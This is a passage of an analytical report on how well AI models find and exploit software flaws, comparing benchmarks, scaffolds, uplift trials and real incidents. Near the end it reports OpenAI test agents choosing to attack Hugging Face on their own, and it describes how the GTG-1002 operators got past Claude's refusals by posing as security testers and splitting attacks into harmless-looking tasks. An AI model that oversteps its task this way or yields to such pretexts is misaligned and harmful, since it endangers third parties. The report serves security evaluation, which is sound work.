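| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 2 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 1 of 3 | F |

Six models had three runs each on the repaired code, and they wrongly flagged it as vulnerable in 12 of the 18. This greatly weakens the first result, because a model that calls almost all code vulnerable will also flag almost all the code that really is. Fort acknowledges that his prompt probably encouraged the models to report something.

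He also told the models which defences were missing and asked how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They all chose a suitable general technique. None found Mythos Preview's way around a limit on the size of the attack, although some proposed plausible-sounding alternatives. Nobody ran these proposals, so they are evidence of what the models know, but not of whether they could build the exploit.

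### One real flaw in 10,000 functions

The error rate matters much more in a real search, where nearly all the code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them contains a flaw. A model that always detects the flaw and also flags two thirds of the sound functions produces 6,666 false alarms and one correct report. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per report, checking them all takes about 1,100 hours, or more than six months of full-time work.

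The general formula for the chance that a flagged function really has a flaw is

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where *p* is the share of functions with a flaw, *s* is the share of flawed functions that the model flags, and *f* is the share of sound functions that it flags. With *p* = 0.0001, *s* = 1 and *f* = 2/3, the chance is 0.015%.

| Share of sound functions flagged | False alarms | Chance that a report is correct |
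|---|---|---|
| 67% (12 of 18) | 6,666 | 0.015% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |

Among 10,000 sound functions, even a model that wrongly flags only one in a hundred would raise a hundred false alarms, making the real flaw hard to find. A model that flagged one sound function in a thousand would be far more useful even if it missed the flaw half the time, particularly since running it again costs little.

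The 67% error rate is probably higher than it would be on ordinary code, because a repaired function looks almost exactly like a vulnerable one and is unusually hard to judge. The rate also varied a lot between models. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes, but three runs are too few to show that it is reliable, since a model that was wrong half the time would get all three right one time in eight.

Asking the same model again can remove random errors, but not errors the model makes every time. Three of the models were wrong in all three runs, most often because they relied on the false premise that a negative number could get past the new check. Running the program does help with such errors, which is why the crash oracle was so important to Anthropic's scaffold.

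### How much of the search was choosing the code?

Fort concluded that a company's advantage in this field comes from its system rather than its model. He divides the work into scanning a large body of code, detecting a flaw, checking it, repairing it and possibly exploiting it, and argues that only some of these tasks need a leading model. Anthropic's own scaffold ranks files, runs many agents in parallel and filters the results, much as AISLE's does. If cheap models can detect flaws, a defender can afford to have them scan all the code.

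Fort chose the function that the cheap models examined, so they only had to recognise the flaw in one short piece of code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it among hundreds of files. He accepts that his results are an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, but he argues that a good scaffold would narrow the code down in the same way.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much difference this selection makes. Semgrep, which sells software that scans code for flaws, gave five models either the whole file with the FreeBSD flaw or just the function, and ran each version eight times. The table shows how often a model's main finding was the right one. It leaves out DeepSeek R1 because Semgrep's written account of how well it did doesn't match its scores.

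| Model | Whole file | Function only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The choice of code clearly affected the results here more than the choice among these four models. The table slightly understates Opus 4.6's performance, because in seven of its eight whole-file runs it reported something else first and then reached the right function. On the OpenBSD flaw, only one of the 40 whole-file runs, by Qwen, had the right function as its main finding. Given just the function, Opus 4.6 fully explained the flaw in one of eight runs and came close in the other seven.

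Semgrep's results don't fully support its conclusion that the other models could not find these flaws without very revealing hints. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw twice when given the whole file. Semgrep also didn't run Mythos Preview, so its experiment can't show that Mythos Preview would have done better in eight attempts. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, and its agents could test their guesses by running the program.

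Vidoc Security, another security firm, got better results from the same public models. Its *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD finding and that Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one. Both models only partly reproduced another of Anthropic's showcase flaws, a 16-year-old error in the video software FFmpeg. Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Since both firms used the same model, the difference probably comes from their set-ups.

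The security researcher Sean Heelan had documented the effect of selecting code a year earlier, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025). He used OpenAI's o3 model, with no scaffold or tools, to study the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He first tested it on a flaw he had found himself. o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs when he selected about 3,300 lines of relevant code, but in only 1 of 100 when he gave it about 12,000 lines. Another of the 12,000-line runs described a similar flaw that nobody had known about.

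o3 found the Linux zero-day with Heelan's help. According to his account, he knew which part of the kernel to examine and which lines of code belonged together, and he read through o3's reports to find the one that described the new bug.

His numbers also partly support Fort. The 100 longer runs covered 1.2 million lines. The model could have read the same number of lines in 100 runs on each of the three or four shorter pieces. At a success rate of 8%, the runs on the piece with the flaw would have found it eight times instead of once. A scaffold can divide the code this way without knowing where the flaw is, but this only works if the lines that cause the flaw end up in the same piece. Heelan used his expertise to make sure they did.

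### AISLE's scan of a whole kernel

AISLE answered the objection by building a scanner that reads every file. Fort's *System Over Model* describes the scanner as a program of about 1,700 lines in which a cheap model writes a security briefing on each file, searches the file for flaws, and then reviews each finding over several rounds. The model can search the rest of the code for a piece of text, but it can't run anything.

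Fort first repeated the FreeBSD test with six models, which now had to find the flaw in a file of 1,653 lines. They found it in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in just 1 of 18. Three of these models had also taken part in the first experiment, so they show what changed when the model stayed the same:

- With the function alone and a single question, the three models found the flaw in 9 of 9 runs and wrongly flagged the repaired code in 4 of 9.
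- With the whole file and the scanner, they found it in 6 of 9 and wrongly flagged the repaired code in 1 of 9.

This is fairly good evidence that a scaffold can reduce a cheap model's false alarms, though it also makes the model miss the flaw more often. But the scanner's figure counts only false reports of this flaw. A run could report three other, nonexistent flaws in the repaired file and still count as correct.

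The bigger test was FreeBSD's whole kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scanner used gpt-5.4-nano, the cheapest model in OpenAI's range, and took ten hours. Hundreds of findings remained after the scanner reviewed its results. Fort's team then examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from coding assistants, and reported several bugs to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one, and another, a memory error about 26 years old, was still under investigation when Fort wrote. All the scans and tests cost less than $100 in total.

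A very cheap model can find real, unknown bugs without anybody choosing the code for it. But we don't have a count of how many of the hundreds of findings were real, or of how many flaws the scanner missed. Fort says it would probably miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full product had found in the encryption software OpenSSL. He also reports some candidate bugs in OpenBSD, but does not claim that the scanner found the 27-year-old flaw there.

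An independent test, *System Over Model, Tested*, gives some idea of the false alarms. Its author, clearbluejar, ran AISLE's scanner with two free models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the famous flaw. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings passed the scanner's review. The author read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the famous flaw. With GPT-OSS-20b, 21 findings passed, and they did not include the famous flaw either.

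Both misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 repeats of the review. The false alarms were more persistent, so the author added a stage in which the same model has to show that an attacker could reach each reported flaw. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. The new stage kept the famous flaw all five times it received it. The author sells training in building such systems, but has published the runs and the code so that others can check them.

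AISLE and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in this argument. AISLE sells a system that works with many models, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters most, while Anthropic benefits if they believe its newest model can do things no other model can. Each company also designed its own tests and chose which results to feature.

AISLE's later claims are harder to use as evidence about models. Fort claims in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws, though not at writing exploits. He counts three publicly credited FreeBSD flaws for each company, and five for AISLE against one for Anthropic in an April 2026 OpenSSL release. The projects' maintainers confirmed these flaws. But the two companies may have spent very different amounts of time and money on each project, so the counts show that AISLE is good at finding flaws without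 showing why.

A good model can also perform poorly in a product that doesn't suit the task. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested Mythos in Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, on a kind of web flaw that lets users open other people's records. Mythos in Claude Security ranked 15th of 17 by share of known flaws found, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. The result is weak evidence about the model because Claude Security looks for many kinds of flaw at once and Semgrep scored it differently from the others.

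### Reports from Cloudflare, curl and Mozilla

Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, tested Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) takes its title from the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access. Cloudflare's first instinct had been to point an ordinary coding agent at a whole repository. It found that one session could usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line repository before the context window filled up. It therefore built a scaffold with eight stages:

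1. **Recon:** agents map the repository and draw up a list of narrow tasks.
2. **Hunt:** about fifty agents at a time each look for one kind of flaw in one area, and can run code to test their ideas.
3. **Validate:** a separate agent tries to disprove each finding.
4. **Gapfill:** areas that the hunters covered poorly go back on the list.
5. **Dedupe:** the scaffold merges findings with the same cause.
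6. **Trace:** agents check whether an outsider could reach the flaw.
7. **Feedback:** confirmed routes of attack become new tasks.
8. **Report:** an agent writes up the result in a fixed format.

Cloudflare also ran other leading models in the same scaffold. Those models found "a fair number" of the same bugs but tended to stop after describing one, whereas Mythos Preview combined several minor bugs into a working attack. This result agrees with Anthropic's Firefox test. Cloudflare doesn't sell AI models, although it does sell defences against such attacks.

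The comparison has two weaknesses. Cloudflare gives no numbers, so we can't tell whether "a fair number" means a third of the bugs or nearly all of them. Cloudflare had also used Mythos Preview to adapt the scaffold to its own strengths, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage.

The results for curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, were much less favourable. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, never got direct access to the model, so somebody else ran the scan and sent him the report. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. His team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false alarms and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described, with hardly any mistakes, about twenty bugs that were not classed as vulnerabilities.

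Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing". He had a good basis for comparison, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. But those tools had already removed the easy bugs, which Stenberg himself says made new ones harder to find. A fair comparison would run every tool on the same version of curl, from before those fixes.

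The scan seems to have missed flaws in curl that were there to be found. A few weeks later, Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) reported twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record for the project. Most probably came from researchers using other tools. The cause could be a limit of Mythos Preview or of a single scan with an unknown scaffold and budget, and Stenberg's account doesn't show which. AISLE reports a similar result from the summer, when it found six flaws in curl after systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had reported none.

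Mozilla's experience with Firefox was closer to Anthropic's account. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with 271 of the 423 security flaws it fixed in April 2026. A web browser is much larger than curl and offers many more ways to attack it. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mozilla considered the model as good as elite human researchers but saw no entirely new kinds of flaw among its findings. The 271 flaws can't be compared directly with the 112 reports from Opus 4.6, because the two searches may have differed greatly in cost.

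### A better model or a bigger budget?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and judged discovery and exploit development separately. For exploit development, it combined about fifteen benchmarks, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's ranges, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. The case for a real jump is still strong, because the index is consistent with the Firefox test and Cloudflare's report.

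The index also helps explain why people disagreed so much. Some of the first comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum.

Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had published. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise looks like an effect of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The full amount would pay for five million runs at $20 each, the cost per run of the OpenBSD search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

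To separate the two explanations, testers would have to give an old model and a new one the same budget on the same code. Anthropic's test on open-source projects comes closest, but it gave the models the same number of runs, not the same budget. Fort estimates that Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If that is right and the runs were about equally long, Anthropic paid five times as much for a little over twice as many crashes, so Opus 4.6 may well have found simple crashes at a lower cost per crash. The costs can't be compared this way for the ten cases in which Mythos Preview took control of the program, because Opus 4.6 never did so in about 7,000 runs.

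## What does a human operator add, and what does the model add to the operator?

At a university hacking competition with 17 new challenges, an AI agent working alone solved 12 and outscored all but one of the human teams. When its developers went back to the five challenges it had failed and stepped in occasionally, it solved two more, enough for first place. Of the 95 human competitors, 41 could use the same Claude models through a chat assistant. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, conclude that these players' poor prompts often held them back more than the models' reasoning did. A person can therefore make the result better or worse than the agent would achieve alone, so we can't interpret a score without knowing what the person did.

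### Seven kinds of help

| Kind of help | Example | What the person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get a copy of this file" | What counts as success |
| Target | A particular server, or one function in a large program | Where to look |
| Plan | An ordered list of stages | The route |
| Hint | The name of the file that matters | A fact about the solution |
| Correction | "That password didn't work" | Notice of a mistake |
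| Restart | Stopping a stuck run and starting again | Another attempt |
| Verification | Checking that a reported flaw is real | A judgement on the result |

Selecting code for a model to read, which mattered so much in the dispute over Mythos Preview, is help with the target.

A count of human interventions can be misleading, because a restart and a decisive hint each count as one. Suppose an agent has to find a password in one of 1,000 files and takes a minute to read each file. If a person restarts the agent, it gets another attempt, which pass@k can account for, but it still has to search the files and may have lost its record of the ones it had ruled out. If the person names the right file, the agent needs one minute instead of about 500 on average, and it skips the search that the test was supposed to measure.

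Restarts can also carry information, though. Somebody who knows the solution could steer the agent without giving any hints, by watching ten runs and restarting each one that goes in the wrong direction. One way to check whether an operator's action carried information is to ask whether a program that knows nothing about the solution could have done the same thing. A timer can restart a run after an hour without output, and ExploitBench's scaffold automatically sends reminders to keep working, but neither could name the right file.

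### What a log of interventions should contain

One of the two extra challenges in Tang and colleagues' competition shows what a log might look like. The agent had to study a program that reveals a flag when somebody enters the right password. The program needed a screen, which the agent's sandbox didn't have, so the agent spent its whole budget trying to start the program. On the second try, a person experienced in analysing compiled programs helped the agent three times.

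| What had gone wrong | What the person did | Kind of help | Could an uninformed program have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent kept trying to start the program | Told it to study the program's code instead | Correction and plan | It could have detected the loop, but not proposed the alternative |
| A firewall blocked the download of a standard file | Supplied the file | Repair of the test environment | Yes, if the testers had installed the file beforehand |
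| The agent had worked out the decryption but still had no flag | Checked the decryption, then told it to look at more of the code | Verification and hint | No |

Supplying the file doesn't fit any of the seven kinds, so a log needs another category for repairs to the environment. A full log would also give the time of each intervention, the person's exact words, how much of the budget the agent had used, what the agent did next, and whether the person already knew the solution. It should include help that made no difference, because otherwise every hint in the log will look decisive.

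Even a full log can't show what would have happened without the help. To find out, testers could save a copy of the agent's state just before each intervention, then continue from it several times with the help and several times without. If the agent succeeds in nine of ten continuations with a hint and four of ten without it, the hint raised the success rate by about 50 percentage points at that point in the run. Tang and colleagues have no such comparison. The agent had already made up to three unaided attempts at each of the five challenges, so human help probably did make the difference, but another unaided attempt might have solved one of them.

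### Why "Level 3" means different things

Several groups have proposed scales that summarise a system's independence in a single number. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

- **Level 0:** a person works without any tools, which is practically impossible.
- **Level 1:** a person makes every decision and uses conventional security tools.
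- **Level 2:** a language model helps with planning, and the person carries out the plan.
- **Level 3:** the system plans, scans and exploits, but needs a person for unusual cases and for checking results.
- **Level 4:** the system also proposes repairs, with some human oversight.
- **Level 5:** the system does everything in all conditions. No such system exists.

The scale clearly separates a chatbot that gives advice (Level 2) from an agent that acts (Level 3). It is less useful for judging attacks, because the main difference between Levels 3 and 4 is the ability to repair flaws. An agent that broke into every target without help but couldn't fix anything would not fit Level 4.

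Mayoral-Vilches also counts a system as having a human in the loop if people review its output later. His example is XBOW, a hacking system that topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws. XBOW's makers called it fully autonomous, but their security team reviewed its reports before submitting them. He is right that people contributed to the result, since they could remove false reports. But they reviewed the reports after XBOW had found the flaws, so their review is weak evidence of how much help XBOW needed to find them.

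*Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a general scale based on who leads the work. It runs from a tool, which the human fully controls, through a consultant and a collaborator to an expert, which leads while the human gives feedback or performs subtasks. The expert level describes the agent in the competition quite well, since the agent led the work while a person fetched a file.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) puts 39 of 47 offensive systems at Level 3 and finds that such systems largely operate without human approval, while Mayoral-Vilches's Level 3 requires a person to check the results. A level also describes a system in general, but the amount of human help varies from run to run. The competition agent had the same model and tools in both modes, so readers can tell which successes involved a person only from a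 log.

### Tests that vary the guidance

In *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Bakker and Hastings (2025) gave GPT-4o the beginner exercises in Bandit, an online hacking game. Their program could run 25 of the game's levels. GPT-4o solved 18 without help, solved two more after a hint about a filename, and failed five. The reported 80% success rate includes the two levels solved with hints, and without them it is 72%.

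The filename hint partly replaced information that human players already have. The right file had the number of the next level in its name, which a human player would probably notice, but GPT-4o didn't know which level it was on. On two other levels, extra help made no difference. The program also opened a new session for each command, so GPT-4o could not move to another folder and stay there. This probably made it fail at least one level, where its commands closely resembled the correct solution. Part of the apparent need for human help therefore came from the scaffold's limitations.

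Cybench introduced a more systematic form of guidance in 2024. It breaks a task into subtasks, each with its own question and check. For example, the subtasks for retrieving a secret might be to find the leaked passwords, find the insecure code, write the exploit and retrieve the secret. This lets testers measure partial progress, but the questions also give the agent a plan, so answering them all shows that the agent can carry out the stages but not that it would have thought of them itself.

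*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of guidance in attacks that move from one computer to others on a company network. With an expert's plan, the agent received a fixed list of tasks and a check for each one. With its own plan, it received background facts about the network but had to write the list itself. In the fully autonomous mode, it had only the goal, its starting position and whatever it could discover. The table shows the tasks each model completed in the easier of two scenarios.

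| Model | Expert's plan | Agent's own plan | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | – |

Three models completed the whole attack with the expert's plan. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 17 minutes with about 129,000 tokens. In the fully autonomous mode, it worked for more than three hours, used 1.25 million tokens and never got into the final target. The plan helped a lot, but it also included hints, since some of its tasks named the tool or technique to use.

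The other two columns are hard to compare with the first because the agents chose their own tasks, and an agent can raise its percentage by listing many easy steps. Sonnet 4.5 completed 80% of its tasks in the fully autonomous mode without reaching the goal. Opus 4.5, working from its own plan, failed to obtain the administrator's password but found another way to the protected file. Whether the agent reached the file is a better measure than the share of tasks it completed.

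A good plan was also not enough in the harder scenario, where no model completed more than six of the expert's ten tasks. Mamun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is often carrying out and checking the steps, not thinking of them. All their figures come from the best of several runs, so they don't measure how often an agent would succeed.

### RAND's randomised trial

These experiments measure what guidance adds to an agent, but measuring what AI adds to a person requires a comparison with people who don't have it. An early study by Meta, in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), compared how the same 62 employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems, performed with and without AI. They spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both a search engine and the model Llama 3 405B. Since the hour with AI always came second,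 any difference could also be due to practice, tiredness or the choice of challenge.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by deciding at random who gets the AI. RAND, a non-profit research institute, ran one for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that half of the 157 participants had access to AI. Participants were either novices or "technical" users, some of whom had a background in security, and they had eight hours. The models, used as chatbots, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

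The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. They formed three attack chains, which participants had to complete from beginning to end. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

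That doesn't mean the uplift was zero. Suppose half the participants were novices, so that about 39 had AI and 39 didn't. If 58% of those with AI and 40% of those without it finished the easiest chain, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −4 to 40 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 18 points, the trial would have needed nearly 120 novices in each group. The difference in uplift between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates.

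When almost everyone fails, as on the harder chains, a trial that records only success or failure can't distinguish useless AI from AI that takes people from a tenth of the way to two thirds. Measuring partial progress helps. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, and they think it gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points to capture partial progress, and also recording how people use the AI. In that study, the AI confused volunteers by inventing details about the laboratory equipment.

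Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these results weren't statistically significant either. They also include only people who finished, so if AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, an individual's true speedup could be larger.

Half of the participants with AI had a request refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. These refusals, like the tasks that Codex CLI blocked in CyberPersistBench, should count when estimating how much ordinary access helps an attacker, but not when measuring the models' skill. Refusals also depend on the user. In Tang and colleagues' competition, 91% of the refusals and other safety-filter errors occurred in conversations with people who had little experience of using AI for security work.

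### The same challenges with AI agents

A few months later, RAND tried the same challenges with AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in less than an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only to work around processes that had stopped responding. A timer could probably have done much of that, so the human help was close to the minimum possible.

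The contrast with the trial is striking, but at least three things had changed:

- **The model:** the 4.6 models replaced models from 2025.
- **The scaffold:** Claude Code ran its own commands and read the results, while the participants had used chatbots.
- **The operator:** RAND's researchers wrote the prompts and watched the runs instead of novices and technical users doing the attack themselves.

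We therefore can't tell from the retest how much of the improvement came from better models. The retest included no novices, so it did not test Sperisen and colleagues' conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, though the simple prompts make that plausible. One model also used progress that a different model had left on the same target, so at least one run had an easier start.

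The table shows which combinations of model, scaffold and operator somebody has tried on RAND's challenges.

| Who or what does the work | 2025 models | 4.6 models |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with a chatbot | RAND's trial: almost no success on the harder chains | Not tested |
| Novice directing Claude Code | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Code with a fixed, simple prompt | Not tested | RAND's retest: solved everything |

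The gap at the bottom left is the cheapest to fill. Testers would run Opus 4.1, one of the models in the trial, in the same version of Claude Code as Opus 4.6, with the same prompts and budget. This comparison would isolate the effect of the model within Claude Code. Each run would need a fresh copy of the target so that no agent could benefit from an earlier agent's work. At the retest's prices, ten repetitions of every challenge would cost less than $200.

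To fill the top right cell, testers would give novices Opus 4.6 as a chatbot, with the same eight hours as in the original trial. They should also recruit a new group to use Opus 4.1, since later participants may have more experience with AI than the original ones. For the middle row, novices would direct Claude Code themselves with each model. To study the operator as well, testers could repeat the two human rows with technical users. A log of interventions and refusals would show whether people helped or hindered the agents.

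The pattern of results would indicate where to look for the cause:

- If Opus 4.1 in Claude Code solved the harder chains, the main obstacle in 2025 was probably the chat format or the people carrying out the model's advice.
- If it failed, but novices succeeded with Opus 4.6 as a chatbot, the better model would be the main explanation.
- If only Opus 4.6 in Claude Code succeeded, the improvement would have needed both.

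The human groups could be small if the uplift is large. Detecting an uplift of 18 points takes nearly 120 people per group, but ten per group would be enough if novices went from almost no success on the harder chains to succeeding nine times out of ten.

The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who ran Opus 4.1 in Claude Code on the 17 competition challenges. It solved 8, so an agent with a 2025 model could already do a lot without a person. The choice of model also made a large difference within the same scaffold. Claude Code solved 3 challenges with the older Haiku 3.5 and 11 with Sonnet 4.5. These challenges were different from RAND's, so the results can't fill the gap in the table, but I'd guess from them that both the model and the scaffold contributed to RAND's result.

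### Do weaker users gain more?

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied attackers with very little skill, whom security professionals call script kiddies. In their human study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks, some using code written by language models from mid-2025 and others using only the internet. With the code, participants got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better in seven of the eight tasks.

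A second analysis treated each task as a separate small experiment and combined the results. It estimated a 59% chance that a random attempt with AI-written code would get further than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not statistically significant. The two analyses are compatible because eight tasks are too few to show how much the effect varies between tasks. The finding also concerns steps rather than completed attacks, so it agrees fairly well with RAND's finding that novices gained most at the beginning.

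Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused when given a task one step at a time, whereas half of the AI users in RAND's study met refusals. But Che's team had already divided each task into steps, and experts had checked that the steps were feasible. A novice working alone would have to come up with that plan.

Weaker participants gained the most. Those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of this gain could be regression to the mean, since people who do badly partly through bad luck tend to do better next time, with or without AI.

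Other evidence suggests the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, a security training company, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams with AI did considerably better than those without, while less skilled teams with AI did worse. The teams weren't assigned at random, so those with agents may have differed in other ways, which makes this weaker evidence about cause than a randomised trial.

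Task difficulty could explain much of the disagreement. Experts succeed at easy tasks without AI, so only novices have much to gain there. On harder tasks, novices may fail even with AI, while experts can use it to get past the step where they were stuck. RAND's 18 points came from its easiest chain, and Che and colleagues chose tasks that novices could attempt, so neither result shows who would gain most from AI in a difficult attack.

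### Why uplift and autonomous success diverge

As a formula, uplift is

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{person with AI}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{person alone})$$

An autonomous test measures something else, the probability that the AI succeeds with nobody helping it. This number doesn't appear in the formula, so a model can score high on one measure and low on the other, as in these invented cases:

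| Case | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who uses a strong model as a chatbot | 5% | 80% | 20% | 15 points |
| Expert who directs a weak agent | 40% | 10% | 65% | 25 points |
| Expert who directs a strong agent | 85% | 80% | 95% | 10 points |

The weak agent provides the most uplift here, because it can do the tedious work and the expert can help when it gets stuck. The strong agent adds little for an expert who would usually have succeeded without it.

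Tang and colleagues' records show how a novice can hold back a strong model. Players most often pasted in the whole challenge with a request such as "solve this". They then typically ran whatever the assistant suggested and sent back the output, with a median delay of 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. They were slower than a scaffold and rarely added any judgement. People with more experience of using AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, and those with less in 27%. The more experienced users often knew more about security too, so better prompts may not explain the whole difference.

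Experts gave the assistant facts it couldn't otherwise have had, such as that a server seemed to be delaying its replies deliberately. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar pattern in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, most of which were not about hacking. People made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well.

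An agent that acts by itself particularly helps novices. With a chatbot, they have to carry out every step, so their own mistakes limit the result. If they instead start an agent and leave it alone, they should succeed about as often as it does in an autonomous test with the same prompt, budget and safety filters. On RAND's harder chains, where novices almost always failed, the uplift could be close to 100 percentage points. But RAND gave the agents targets built to be vulnerable, so the retest doesn't show how well a novice would choose a target.

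## Who carried out a real attack that involved AI?

Investigators of a real attack have to work out who did what from the records that survive. They can't save every prompt or rerun the attack with one component changed, as testers can in a laboratory. In most of the well-documented cases, people chose the targets and a language model carried out much of the technical work. The exception is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents chose that target themselves while taking a test.

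### What the records show and miss

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The AI provider's logs | Prompts, replies and their timing | Work with other models or by hand, and whether a reported success was real |
| The agent's transcripts | Commands, their results and the model's written reasoning | Gaps, falsified entries and anything people did outside the run |
| The victim's forensic records | What happened on its computers | Which model sent the commands, and who chose the target |
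| The operator's server and tools | Instructions, settings and stolen files | Activity on other servers, and work the operator did by hand |

A victim working alone may be able to tell that AI agents carried out an attack, but not which model they ran. In its first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face correctly concluded from a log of more than 17,000 events that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it. The company couldn't identify the model, but suggested that it was either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight model without restrictions. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, and most of them ran an unreleased research model that fitted neither description.

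A provider knows which model replied, but it has to infer from the timing whether a person or a program sent each request. A person can't type several requests a second, so a program must have sent requests that arrive that fast. The speed doesn't show whether the model or the program decided what to do next.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

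The operators chose the targets and entered them into a framework they had built around Claude Code. They got past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to several copies of Claude. It tracked progress, moved the attack from one phase to the next and combined the results.

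Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for analysing compiled software. The group's own programming mainly connected them to Claude. Anthropic concludes that hacking ability increasingly comes from combining widely available tools. If so, the framework that combined them was an important part of this result.

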